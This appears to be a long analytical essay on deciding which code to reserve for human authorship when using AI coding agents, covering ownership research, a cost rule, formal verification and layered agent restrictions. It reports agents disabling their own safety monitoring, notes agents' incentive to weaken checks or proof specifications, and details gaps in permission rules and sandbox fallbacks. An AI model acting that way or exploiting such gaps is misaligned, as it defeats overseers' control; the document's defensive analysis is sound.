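On 1 May 2026, the US agency CISA (2026) and its partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*. The guidance recommends never giving AI agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and using them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, according to PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026). AutoKaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch* quotes its advice that organisations put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency until security practices mature.

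That advice covers all kinds of agents and mostly concerns their actions. AWS also wants a person to approve an agent's irreversible actions. To apply the criterion to code, a team has to ask whether the code will do something irreversible when it later runs without an agent. The script that erases old accounts belongs on the list, as does the code that sets the dose in an insulin pump, since fixing the code can't undo a wrong dose already given. Large companies may consider more broadly how serious a failure would be, as with Amazon's list of about 335 critical systems.

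Developers seem similarly reluctant to let AI run systems. In a survey that eu-LISA cites, fewer than a quarter planned to delegate deployment and monitoring to it.

A mistake is reversible only if the team can undo the harm as well as the code change. The shop can restore yesterday's login code in `auth` in a minute, but a stranger who copied the customer database in the meantime still has it. Even irreversible mistakes can be too trivial to justify reserving a component. The shop can't recall a newsletter with a spelling mistake in it, but nobody would keep agents away from the newsletter because of that.

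### Faults that tests miss

Who wrote a component matters less if automatic checks reliably catch its faults. But AWS points out that an agent's code can pass every rule-based check and still be wrong, for example by using another program's functions incorrectly.

Code that compares secrets is a good example. When a customer's browser sends the shop a login token, a long random code that proves they have signed in, the server compares it with the stored one. An ordinary comparison stops at the first character that differs, so a guess takes slightly longer to fail if its first character is correct. An attacker who can measure the difference can find the token one character at a time. For a token of 32 characters with 16 possibilities each, that takes at most 512 different guesses, each repeated many times to average out network delays. Guessing the whole token at once could take 16³² attempts,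 a number with 39 digits.

The flawed code would pass a normal test, which checks that the server accepts the right token and refuses a wrong one. The fix is to compare tokens in a way that takes the same time wherever they differ. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) recommends this kind of comparison for session identifiers, authentication tokens and password hashes.

The foundation gives this advice in its instructions for an AI assistant, which suggests a limit to the criterion. Functional tests miss the fault, but it is easy to describe, and a team can write an automatic rule that rejects ordinary comparisons of tokens. Tests can therefore miss faults in a component that does not need a human author. The criterion also covers code that nobody would reserve, such as the code that sets the shop's new colours, because no test can determine whether they look good.

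The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, recommends writing security-critical tests by hand for authentication, authorisation, input validation and cryptography, because tests from the agent that wrote the code provide no independent assurance. ANSSI is concerned with much the same parts of a program but wants people to write the code itself, which OWASP allows AI to write if a human owns it.

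I think OWASP's choice is often the cheaper one, but it works only for behaviour that somebody can describe in a test.

### Code that governs the agents

Some code controls what agents may do or checks what they have done, and a fault in it can hide faults everywhere else. This code includes the agents' monitors and permission settings, the build pipeline that tests and ships their changes, and the graders that score their work.

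Agents are also a particular concern here because they usually work towards a result that a check can block, so weakening the check may be the shortest way to finish. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

OWASP treats rules files such as AGENTS.md as security-critical because one malicious edit can influence everything the agent writes afterwards. It recommends requiring explicit approval for any change to them. It gives similar advice about files that run automatically when developers build, install, test or deploy a program, including the workflow files in `.github`. The shop's ownership file already assigns `.github` to the security team. But AGENTS.md usually sits at the top of the repository, where only the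 general default applies, so any engineer could approve a change to the agent's instructions.

GitHub puts some of these controls out of the agent's reach. *Under the hood*, which describes GitHub's system for running agents automatically in a repository, assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't. The agent runs in a closed container without access to passwords or other secrets. It can only propose updates, and after it finishes, separate programs check them against limits on type and number, such as three pull requests per run. This protects the controls while the agent is working, but a team that has an agent write and maintain them loses part of the separation.

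Files that govern agents often have other uses, which makes this criterion hard to apply. In a JavaScript project, `package.json` can contain commands that run whenever somebody installs the program, so OWASP wants extra scrutiny of that section. The same file lists the project's outside packages, and a routine update may change only a version number. If an organization reserves the whole file, its security team will spend a lot of time approving version numbers. Tests have the same problem, because agents need to write them for ordinary features. OWASP suggests an automatic rule that flags changes that delete tests or reduce the number of checks, which is much narrower than reserving every test file.

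### A rule for deciding

Most of these criteria indicate how bad a fault would be. Severity is a reason to take care over a component, but it is a reason for a person to write the component only if a person is less likely than an agent to introduce the fault.

A simple rule combines the two. Let pA be the chance that a change contains a serious fault if an agent writes it, and pH the chance if a person does. Both count only faults that remain after the usual tests and review. L is the loss if such a fault reaches customers, and C is the extra cost of human work. The team should reserve the component for human authorship when

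(pA − pH) × L > C

The left side is the average loss that human authorship prevents.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The shop wants to change how `auth` handles sessions, and a serious fault would cost it £500,000. An agent's change, with the owner's review, costs £500 and has a 2% chance of a serious fault. A developer's change, with a colleague's review, costs £2,500 and has a 1% chance. Human authorship therefore costs £2,000 more but reduces the average loss by £5,000 (1% of £500,000), so the shop should reserve the code.

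The same method works for deciding whether review is worthwhile. Suppose an agent's change with automatic checks alone costs £100 and has a 4% chance of a serious fault:

| How the shop makes the change (all figures invented) | Cost of the work | Chance of a serious fault | Average loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent writes, automatic checks only | £100 | 4% | £20,000 | £20,100 |
| Agent writes, owner reviews | £500 | 2% | £10,000 | £10,500 |
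| Developer writes, colleague reviews | £2,500 | 1% | £5,000 | £7,500 |

On these numbers, most of the benefit comes from the owner's review, which saves £9,600. Human authorship saves another £3,000. For a change to button colours, where a serious fault might cost £200, even cutting the chance of a fault by ten percentage points would save only £20, so the shop should leave the change to the agent.

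Suppose a better agent comes out, and its reviewed changes have a 0.5% chance of a serious fault while the developer's stay at 1%. The agent's total falls to £3,000, while the developer's is still £7,500. Reserving the code now costs the shop an average of £4,500 more, of which £2,500 comes from additional faults. When the agent is less likely to cause a serious fault, the case against human authorship is strongest for the most critical code, where faults cost the most. If a fault would cost £5 million, human authorship would add £25,000 in average losses from faults.

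British officials have made a version of this argument. ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses* quotes Richard Horne, head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), on the opportunity to disrupt "manually produced software that is consistently vulnerable". He also called for more safeguards around AI-written code. Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference* reports that an NCSC chief technology officer suggested using AI to rewrite critical components in a language that prevents common memory errors. This is nearly the opposite of ANSSI's advice, but both agencies could be right, because ANSSI was writing about the tools of 2024 and the British officials were partly describing what AI might do in future.

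The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for software development* (2026) counts both humans and AI as software developers, and says organisations should not use developers who lack the security knowledge and skills for their task. It also requires peer review of all critical and security-related components. The directorate treats peer review as part of security testing, where it wants AI to supplement traditional practices rather than replace them, so it would be hard to argue that an AI review alone is sufficient.

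This avoids a fixed list that goes out of date, but somebody has to judge whether an agent is competent. IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence* notes, in a commentary on the manual's June edition, that that edition leaves open how to assess an agent's security competence and whether human review can compensate for a model's weaknesses. Both questions are about pA.

The shop couldn't easily answer these questions from its own records. In the first example, human authorship pays for itself if the agent's fault rate exceeds the developer's by more than 0.4 percentage points (£2,000 divided by £500,000). The shop would need about 11,600 changes from the agent and as many from the developer to distinguish a fault rate of 1.4% from one of 1%, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would have to use fault rates from published studies,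 whose code and agents may be quite different from its own.

The rule also uses averages, so ten losses spread over ten years count the same as ten in one week, which could put a company out of business. AWS warns that agents can spread a flawed pattern across many repositories before anyone notices. A company that uses the same agent for all its critical components should therefore be more cautious than the rule implies.

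C also includes more than a developer's wages. AWS argues that people who have to approve everything begin to approve by reflex, so each addition to the reserved list may weaken the review of what is already on it. I would keep the list of components reserved for human authorship very short, and make the owner's approval the default for code with a large L. The list also needs a review date, because AWS expects the boundary between what agents do well and badly to move as models improve, and a pA estimated from last year's agent may be far too high.

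### Why a folder is a poor unit

Even a well-chosen list can fail if the team turns it into a list of folders. Suppose the shop signs customers out after thirty minutes. The reserved file `auth/session.ts` contains the rule:

```ts
import { now } from "../lib/clock";

const THIRTY_MINUTES = 30 * 60 * 1000;   // in milliseconds

export function startSession(customer) {
  return { customer, expiresAt: now() + THIRTY_MINUTES };
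}

export function isExpired(session) {
  return now() >= session.expiresAt;
}
```

The function `now()` comes from `lib/clock.ts`, which is not reserved:

```ts
export function now() {
  return Date.now();   // milliseconds since 1 January 1970
}
```

A colleague asks an agent to fix the dates in a sales report. The report expects seconds, so the agent changes one line of the clock function:

```ts
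  return Math.floor(Date.now() / 1000);
```

The edit fixed the report but changed when logins expire. A session that began before the edit has an expiry time of about 1.8 trillion, in milliseconds, but the clock now returns about 1.8 billion, in seconds, so the session won't expire for some 57,000 years. For a session that begins after the edit, the code adds 1,800,000 to a time in seconds, so the session lasts nearly 21 days. If a customer forgets to sign out of a library computer, the next person to use it within that time can shop as that customer.

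Nothing in `auth` has changed, so the identity team doesn't have to approve the edit. Requiring human authorship wouldn't help either, because a person wrote every line of `session.ts`. If the shop had barred agents from `auth` altogether, the agent could not have corrected the session code even if it had noticed the problem.

More elaborate routing can miss this too. *CODEOWNERS-Aware Escalation for AI Coding Agents* (negiadventures, 2026) proposes giving each pull request a risk score, with points for sensitive folders, words such as "token", missing or inactive owners, and the number of top-level folders involved. A score of four brings in an additional reviewer. If the clock file has an active owner and the description contains none of the listed words, this edit scores one, which is too low to bring in that reviewer.

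The shop could reserve the dependencies as well. If it added `/lib/clock.ts @shop/identity` at the end of the ownership file, the identity team would have to approve the next change to the clock. This is reasonable for one function, but transitive dependencies grow quickly in number. If the session code called four functions, each of those called four more, and each of those another four, the team would have 84 functions to protect. Everybody else who used them would have to wait for the identity team's approval to change them.

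The shop can at least control when it takes changes to outside packages. In September 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate added a requirement to pin dependencies to approved versions, so that a new release has no effect until somebody edits the version number. The shop could treat its own `lib` folder the same way by publishing it as a numbered package and recording inside `auth` which version the login code uses. The sales report would then get the agent's new clock straight away, but the login code would get it only after the identity team accepted it.

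Another remedy is to copy the function into `auth`. The clock function is three lines long, so copying it takes almost no work, and later edits to `lib` can't affect the copy. Copying is a bad idea for anything large or complicated. If somebody fixes a security fault in the original, the copy keeps the fault until the identity team learns of the fix and applies it. A later agent may also merge the two identical functions to tidy up, though here the identity team would have to approve the edit to `auth`.

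The third remedy is to test the behaviour at the boundary, where a customer's request meets the login code. The test sets the computer's clock to noon and signs a customer in. At 12:29 the customer should still be able to open the account page, and at 12:31 the shop should require the password. With the agent's edit, the account page still opens at 12:31, so the test fails and blocks the merge. The test would also catch the problem if an outside package or a new version of Node.js caused it.

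Such a test has to change the time that the real clock reads. Many developers would instead replace `now()` with a fake function that returns fixed times, and the test would then pass without ever running the altered clock. The test also has to run on every pull request, including those that don't touch `auth`. The identity team has to own it, or an agent could change the expected result to match the new behaviour.

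For the clock, I would start with the boundary test, because it protects the rule the shop cares about without giving the identity team more files to approve. That test would not be enough for the function that generates login tokens, because a poor generator can produce tokens that look random and pass simple tests even though an attacker who knows the method can predict the next one. The shop should reserve that function wherever it is stored, or use an established external generator and pin its version.

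The shop can also reduce the damage from a fault that gets through. Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC has asked how fixed technical limits could restrict what code can do if it proves unsafe. For instance, the shop's session database could delete each session after thirty minutes by its own clock. The agent's edit would then not keep anyone signed in longer than the shop intended.

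## Whether human authorship or ownership makes critical code safer

Human ownership takes much less work than human authorship, because a team can take responsibility for far more code than it can write. So the shop needs to know whether faults in `auth` become rarer because a person wrote the code or because somebody looks after it.

Most research on code ownership predates coding agents and doesn't separate authorship from ownership. The person who wrote most of a component usually also maintained it, so researchers measured ownership by counting each person's changes.

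### Ownership and faults in Windows

The best-known study, *Don't Touch My Code!* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2011), examined the binaries, or compiled files, that make up Windows Vista and Windows 7. For each binary, it counted the people who had changed the code, classing those who made less than 5% of the changes as minor contributors and the rest as major. It also recorded the top contributor's share of the changes, then compared all these measures with faults before release and failures after it.

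Binaries with many minor contributors had more of both. A larger share for the top contributor went with fewer failures, but *A Mosaic of Perspectives* (2025), a later study of ownership, notes that this link was weaker. The count of minor contributors also tracked failures more closely than a binary's size, its complexity or how much of it had recently changed, according to a summary by Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*

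*Ownership in the Hands of Accountability at Brightsquid* (2023) explains that many of these minor contributors were major contributors to another component that depended on the one they changed. They needed a change in that component and made it themselves. The agent that altered the shop's clock to fix a sales report did the same. Bird and colleagues' results suggest that such contributors should ask the owner to make the change.

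An earlier report by several of the same researchers, *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010), found the relationship in Windows Vista, the Eclipse programming tool and the Firefox browser, though its strength varied.

### Why the ownership measures add little

In *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software*, Foucault, Falleri and Blanc set out to extend this "ownership law" to seven open-source Java projects. According to *Governing the Commons* (2024), a fuller analysis that Foucault and colleagues published in 2015 confirmed that ownership and faults were related. But the ownership measures mattered little in models that also included a module's length, the number of recent modifications and the number of developers. If the shop already knows that 40 people have made 600 changes to a 5,000-line file, it can guess that the file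 has faults, and learning that the top contributor made 30% of the changes barely improves the guess.

*Examining Ownership Models in Software Teams* (2024) reports similar results from a replication at the software company Brightsquid. The number of contributors to a file affected its failures, but the ownership measures predicted little. Brightsquid puts its developers' accountability to customers ahead of strict code quality, so many people make small changes to the same files.

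At Microsoft, in open-source projects and at Brightsquid, components changed by more people tend to have more faults, though the top contributor's share of the changes is a much less reliable predictor. This gives teams that use agents a reason to worry when many people use them to change the same login code, each for a different purpose.

Even the dependable result is a correlation. A difficult component needs many changes, attracts many developers and has many faults, and appointing an owner would not make it any less difficult. A team may also assign extra developers to a component because it is already failing. To find out whether ownership itself makes a difference, somebody has to change the ownership rule and see whether faults become rarer. *Code Ownership* (2024) reports that no earlier study had tested whether enforcing strong ownership reduces the risk of defects.

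Applying the old results to agents raises a further problem. Suppose an agent writes 180 of the 200 changes to `auth`, and the identity team reads and approves every one. By Bird and colleagues' measure, the agent is the owner, with a 90% share, and a team member who only approves changes is not a contributor. These figures would look excellent whether or not the team read the changes before approving them, so the shop can't use the Windows research to determine whether a named approver is enough.

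Studies that count reviews as well as changes come closer to testing ownership without authorship. *Exploring the Relationship Between Ownership and Contribution Alignment and Code Technical Debt* (2023) describes one that found more post-release faults where developers had both written little of the code and reviewed little of it. This suggests that people can get to know a component partly by reading other people's changes. It is the best support for such ownership in this older work, although the reviewers were reading code that other people had written and could explain.

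The size of the owned component also matters. *Code Ownership and Software Quality* (Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka, 2015), a replication study at Microsoft, reports that advice about whole binaries is usually impossible to follow because a company can't rearrange its architecture to give each binary one clear owner. The shop's rules apply to folders and files, which are at least small enough to change.

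### Who repairs what agents write

Researchers have started to track agents' code after it is merged. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared 6,774 merged pull requests by five coding agents, drawn from popular open-source repositories, with 5,044 by people. They looked for later pull requests that repaired the earlier ones. Candidates had to be merged within 30 days, be labelled as fixes and change at least one of the same files.

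A later change to the same file doesn't necessarily repair the earlier one, so the researchers also had to decide whether each candidate did. Two of them labelled a sample by hand, and a language model labelled the rest. A person then checked 100 further pairs and agreed with 90% of the repairs the model had identified.

In the period with data for both groups, 3.68% of agents' merges needed a verified repair (74 of 2,012), compared with 2.34% of human merges (95 of 4,063). Within the same repositories, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents' merges (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Agents' merges fairly clearly needed repair more often, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

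Factors other than authorship may explain the difference. Agents and people did different tasks, and an earlier study that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite found no recorded human review for 61.4% of agents' pull requests. Lack of ownership could explain part of the gap, since code that nobody reads before it is merged is more likely to need repair afterward. People may also include small repairs in other work, where the search would miss them, while an agent may open a separate pull request for each repair.

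The study also counts repairs of every kind, from a broken button to a security hole in the login page. In the invented example of the shop, human authorship was worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a serious fault by more than 0.4 percentage points. The gap in repairs between agents and people is 1.34 points. If serious faults make up the same share of repairs for both, that share would have to be about 30% before the gap justified writing the login code by hand, and few projects have a share that high.

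Agents did most of this repair work themselves. The agent that had made the original change also opened 69.6% of the verified repairs, people opened 27.4%, and other agents or bots opened the rest. GitHub's Copilot opened 95% of the repairs to its own changes, while people opened 38.4% of the repairs to changes made by OpenAI's Codex. These figures show only who submitted each repair, so a repair counts as the agent's even if a developer noticed the fault and told the agent to fix it.

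Among agents' pull requests in the same repository that changed a similar number of files, one with ten times as many commits as another had 6.1 times the odds of needing a repair. If the identity team has limited time to review changes to `auth`, it should read one that took an agent 30 commits more carefully than one that took three.

Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, seem at first to contradict much of this. They followed 508 files created by agents and 508 created by people in the same 100 repositories, up to the end of January 2026. People made 83.2% of the later commits to the agents' files. A classifier labelled 181 commits to the agents' files as fixes, compared with 284 for the human files.

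The two studies can both be right about who changes the code, because they counted different things. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted repairs within a month, whereas Sawada and colleagues counted every later change, including new features, over at least six months. An agent may often fix its own mistakes in the first week and leave later development to people. The 83.2% figure is also probably too high, because Sawada and colleagues identified agents by account name and so counted a commit as human if a developer ran an agent under their own login.

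The results on faults are harder to reconcile, because the agents' pull requests needed more repairs but their files received fewer fixes. Pull requests include edits to old code, where an agent can break something that already worked, while Sawada and colleagues looked only at new files. They warn that a file may receive few changes because developers find it hard to understand and avoid it, or because nobody uses it. Rahman and Shihab (2026), cited by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, found that agents' code changed less often than human code, but that a larger share of the changes were corrections.

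The claim that agents' code needs more repair therefore depends on whether a researcher counts pull requests or files. With either measure, merged agent code keeps needing work, and people still do a good deal of it. A team that lets agents write a component has to decide who will maintain it.

### Security comparisons with human code

Repairs are a poor guide to security because undiscovered vulnerabilities go unrepaired. Sawada and colleagues summarise several direct tests of AI-written code. Pearce and colleagues gave an early version of GitHub Copilot programming tasks based on common security weaknesses and found vulnerabilities in 40% of the resulting programs. Sankhe and colleagues reported that AI assistance increased productivity by 31.4% and security vulnerabilities by 23.7%. A study by He and colleagues found that after projects adopted coding agents, warnings from static analysis,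 which checks code without running it, rose by 30% and code complexity rose by 41%.

These results justified caution at the time, but they don't provide the two fault rates the shop needs. The 40% figure has no human comparison group. A static-analysis warning may flag an untidy line that no attacker could exploit. A team that produces more code will also have more vulnerabilities in total, even if each line is as safe as before.

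The tools have also changed a great deal since Copilot began as a program that suggested the next few lines of code. Even the agents' pull requests in the two repair studies date from July 2025 or earlier, and newer models have since overtaken the ones that wrote them. None of these studies compares a current agent with an experienced developer by giving both the same login code to write and counting the serious faults that remain after the same review. Without such a comparison, a rule that only people may write `auth` rests on a judgement about risk.

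### Flaws in code that people wrote

Handwritten code also contains many vulnerabilities. Anthropic used a model called Claude Mythos Preview to search open-source projects and collected 23,019 possible vulnerabilities. Outside security firms reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8%, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*. Slashdot's *Mythos Detected 23,000 Vulnerabilities Across 1,000 OSS Projects* reports that more than 1,000 of the confirmed vulnerabilities were of high or critical severity.

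In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had reported after audits with OpenAI and Google models (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, 2026). PHP dates from the 1990s, and thousands of people have had reason to read its code.

Even small programs that many careful people have read can contain serious bugs. xv6 is a teaching operating system that students read to learn how a kernel, the part that controls the machine, works. Its kernel has only 6,657 lines. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports 11 bugs found while using AI agents to prove properties of the kernel, or about one per 600 lines. Some of them would crash it.

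Neither a human author nor many human reviewers can guarantee that code is safe. That doesn't mean an agent would have made fewer mistakes. People wrote nearly all old code, so an audit of it will mostly find human mistakes. Comparing the two would require an equally thorough audit of the same kind of code written by agents.

The audits most directly support having AI review critical code, whoever writes it. The shop could keep agents from changing `crypto` and still ask one to look for flaws there every night. Somebody then has to act on the findings, so an owner is useful even if they wrote none of the component. By 22 May 2026, maintainers had received 1,596 reports from the Mythos project, but only 97 fixes had reached the projects' own code.

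### Proofs in place of authors

A more radical answer is to ask for a proof that the code is correct, whoever wrote it. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that AI would make such proofs cheap enough for ordinary software. If an AI could prove its code correct, he would prefer that code to "handcrafted code (with all its artisanal bugs)".

Such a proof begins with a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. The agent uses a language such as Rocq or Lean to write a chain of logical steps from the program's instructions to the specification. A small program called a proof checker then tests every step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. Nobody has to read the steps, which can number in the millions.

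The largest demonstration on ordinary software is a collaboration between Anthropic and the company Theorem. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

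The project took its specifications from existing fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library a stream of odd inputs and check whether it crashes. A fuzz test might try a billion inputs and still miss one that causes a crash. Claude proved that 239 of these programs would finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on every input smaller than 64 MB, which is far more inputs than any test could try.

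People had written these libraries and tested them with fuzzing for years, but OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found and corrected hundreds of bugs the tests had missed. One of them, in the XML-reading library libexpat, let certain inputs overrun the memory set aside for them. Where Claude had to correct a library first, the proof applies only to the corrected version and doesn't protect organizations that still run the old one.

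The proofs also cover only single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time, compiled for a processor design called RISC-V. They leave out errors between parallel threads, libraries that a program loads while it runs, and faulty hardware. Most web servers use other processors, and each compiled file needs its own proof. The security firm Zellic has begun to extend the method to x86, a far more common design. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents an end-to-end proof for a complete x86 program running on Linux.

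Proving things about the compiled program would help with the shop's folder problem, because a complete compiled program contains both the login code and the functions it calls. If an agent changed the clock in another folder, a proof that sessions end after thirty minutes would fail, even if nobody had listed the clock as a protected path.

### What the specification leaves out

The shop would need more than a proof that its login code doesn't crash. Here is a function that decides whether somebody with an emailed link may reset a customer's password:

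```ts
export function mayReset(token, customer) {
  return true;
}
```

A login function could let any stranger take over any account and still never crash, so a correct proof that it never crashes would not rule out this fault. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) uses the term logic bugs for faults of this kind, in which software breaks the unwritten rules about how it should behave. Many of the worst mistakes in login code are logic bugs, which rarely cause the failures that automatic tools look for.

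The team could prove instead that the function never accepts an invalid token. That rules out the version above, but a function that refuses everybody would satisfy it too:

| What the function does | It never crashes | It never accepts an invalid token | It accepts every valid token and no other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers yes | True | False | False |
| Always answers no | True | True | False |
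| Checks tokens correctly | True | True | True |

Only the statement in the last column describes what the shop wants, and even that depends on the meaning of "valid". A valid token is one that the shop issued to this customer within the last thirty minutes and that nobody has used before. If whoever writes the specification forgets the rule about earlier use, the checker will accept a sound proof that a function meets the specification, even though the function lets anyone who sees the email reset the password again.

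Some fuzz tests check for more than crashes. A test for a compression library may compress a file, expand it and stop if the result differs from the original. A proof about that test also covers the requirement that the two match. But people wrote these tests to find bugs quickly, and *Pre-QED* (2026) questions whether they are suitable for specifying a program.

A specification can also be wrong in ways that are hard to see. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give an example from mathematics. Researchers asked an AI tool to translate the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, because 3^(x+2) is nine times 3^x. The tool added the condition that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

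An agent under pressure to finish could do the same for the shop by adding a harmless-looking condition that no real token meets. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, point out that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove. A second AI is not a dependable check, since in one study they cite, language models that judged AI-written specifications missed a quarter of the failures.

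The proof also relies on a description of the machine, which can itself contain mistakes. The xv6 researchers found a bug in the standard RISC-V model that their proof depended on. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, discusses a bug in a system that engineers had formally verified in part. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to name the properties that have been proved instead of calling software "formally verified". That is sensible advice for a team deciding whether to trust a library.

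### Who owns the specification

Two projects from November 2026 addressed much more than crashes. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. One of these is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. The proofs apply to Signal's code as it stands. People guided an agent in writing the specifications, and other agents then wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The system accepted a proof only if the checker confirmed it against the approved specification, so an agent could not finish early by proving something easier.

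Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptography library in which language models wrote all the code, is more of a challenge to the shop's rule for `crypto`. Its makers, who have long maintained widely used cryptographic libraries, have proofs that each routine computes the right result and takes the same time whatever the secret is. The constant timing rules out the timing attack on login tokens. In 2024, ANSSI advised keeping generative AI away from this kind of code. If the specifications are right, it is hard to see what a human author would add.

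Verified Garbage requires people to review the specifications, which language models also drafted, but not the code or the proofs. Signal's proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions, which have to be correct. For a 2,000-line login component, reading the code might be less work than checking all of that. But many projects can share one processor description, which should reduce the work for each.

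Reviewing a specification takes skill and can be slow. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the cryptography company Succinct reports that when it had Claude formalise a result from a research paper, the definitions took more human effort than the proofs. Claude's definitions worked but were hard to read, and people spent most of their time revising them until an auditor could follow them.

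When code is proved to meet its specification, the owner reviews the specification instead of the code. If the shop keeps its specifications in a folder named `specs`, it can add `/specs/auth/ @shop/identity` and `/specs/crypto/ @shop/security` at the end of its ownership file. The agent can then rewrite the login code as long as the checker still accepts it, but it can't remove the rule about used tokens without the identity team's approval. The checker's settings need the same protection.

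This arrangement suits cryptography best, since published standards already define what the code should do and rarely change. The shop could use a proved cryptography library and give up human authorship of that code once the library has been in use for some years. The login rules are specific to the shop and change whenever somebody adds a feature such as "remember this device". The identity team has to decide what the login code should do before anyone can prove that it works as intended. Until then, the team's review and the tests it owns are the more practical protection.

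## Whether coding agents keep to the limits set for them

Reserving a specification, a test or the whole `crypto` folder for humans only helps if coding agents leave those files alone. A team can ask them to in a rules file. It can also set up an enforcement gate, a mechanism outside the agent that blocks forbidden actions whatever the agent decides. Researchers tested both in 2026, and the results varied considerably with the model and with whether the agent was told why a file was off limits.

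### From a rules file to a refused merge

Four layers can keep an agent out of `crypto`. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Layer | Who or what enforces it | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Rules file | Only the model, if it follows the text | While the agent plans and works |
| Allow and deny settings | The agent's tool, such as Claude Code or Codex | Before each action |
| Operating-system restrictions | The operating system, or a container around the agent | While a command runs |
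| Refusal at merge | The site that hosts the repository | When the change would enter the main branch |

A software team can quickly write a rule for a coding agent by adding a line such as "Do not edit anything in `crypto`" to AGENTS.md, or to CLAUDE.md for Claude Code. The tool then passes the text to the model. Anthropic states in its documentation that such instructions "shape what Claude tries to do" but don't change what Claude Code allows. *CONTEXTCOV* (Sharma, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 public repositories with a file of this kind.

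The settings are agent permission limits that the tool itself applies. For Claude Code, the shop could put these lines in `.claude/settings.json`, a file that every developer on the project shares:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Edit(/crypto/**)"],
    "ask": ["Edit(/auth/**)", "Edit(/deploy/**)"]
  }
}
```

If `crypto` is under a deny rule and `auth` and `deploy` are under ask rules, Claude Code's editing tools refuse to change `crypto` and ask the developer before changing the other two. An ask rule gives little protection if the developer approves requests without reading them carefully. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match, so a narrower allow rule can't make an exception to a deny rule. In a CODEOWNERS file, by contrast, the last matching line overrides the rest, and a developer who edits both sets of rules could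 easily mix them up.

The rule `Write(/crypto/**)` also protects nothing, because Claude Code checks file changes only against Edit rules. If a developer puts `Edit(/crypto/**)` in their personal settings, the rule applies to a `crypto` folder beside those settings, not the one in the project. The shared settings file is itself an ordinary file in the repository, so the shop should add `/.claude/` to its ownership file.

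A company can avoid some of this with managed settings, which an administrator controls. In its guidance on Claude Code, the University of Vermont calls a managed deny rule absolute because users cannot re-allow the action. Anthropic warns that on a machine with neither managed settings nor a company login, an extension the developer has installed can approve an action that a deny rule would refuse.

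File rules cover Claude Code's own tools and the common file commands it recognises, but not every program that a command might start. A team can try to forbid commands one by one, but the list gets long. Roy (2026), in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, describes using Claude Code on a program that simulates fluid flow, where two paths held material that the agent was not supposed to read. Over five weeks, the deny list for those paths grew from 14 rules to 586. The last revision added 30 rules but no new commands, because earlier versions had blocked fifteen commands on one path but not on the other.

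The rules also stopped a lot of harmless work. Roy counted 64 refusals in seven weeks, and in 54 of them the agent had chained several commands together, so one forbidden part blocked the whole line. Roy classed only four of the 64 as concerning protected files, though the sorting method makes that a minimum. This is one researcher's project, but anyone who protects files by listing commands has the same problem.

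Operating-system restrictions don't depend on how the agent words a command. Anthropic offers a sandbox that limits which files and network addresses a shell command can reach, and the limits also apply to any program the command starts. The sandbox is off by default. When it is on, commands can write anywhere in the project folder except where the team has denied access, so the shop has to deny writes to `crypto`. If the sandbox can't start because a package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the team has set Claude Code to exit instead. Another setting stops Claude Code from retrying a blocked command outside the sandbox.

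Claude Code's own file tools run outside this sandbox and follow the permission rules, so the shop needs both the sandbox and the rules. The alternative is to run the whole agent in a container or virtual machine, which Anthropic says puts it all behind one boundary.

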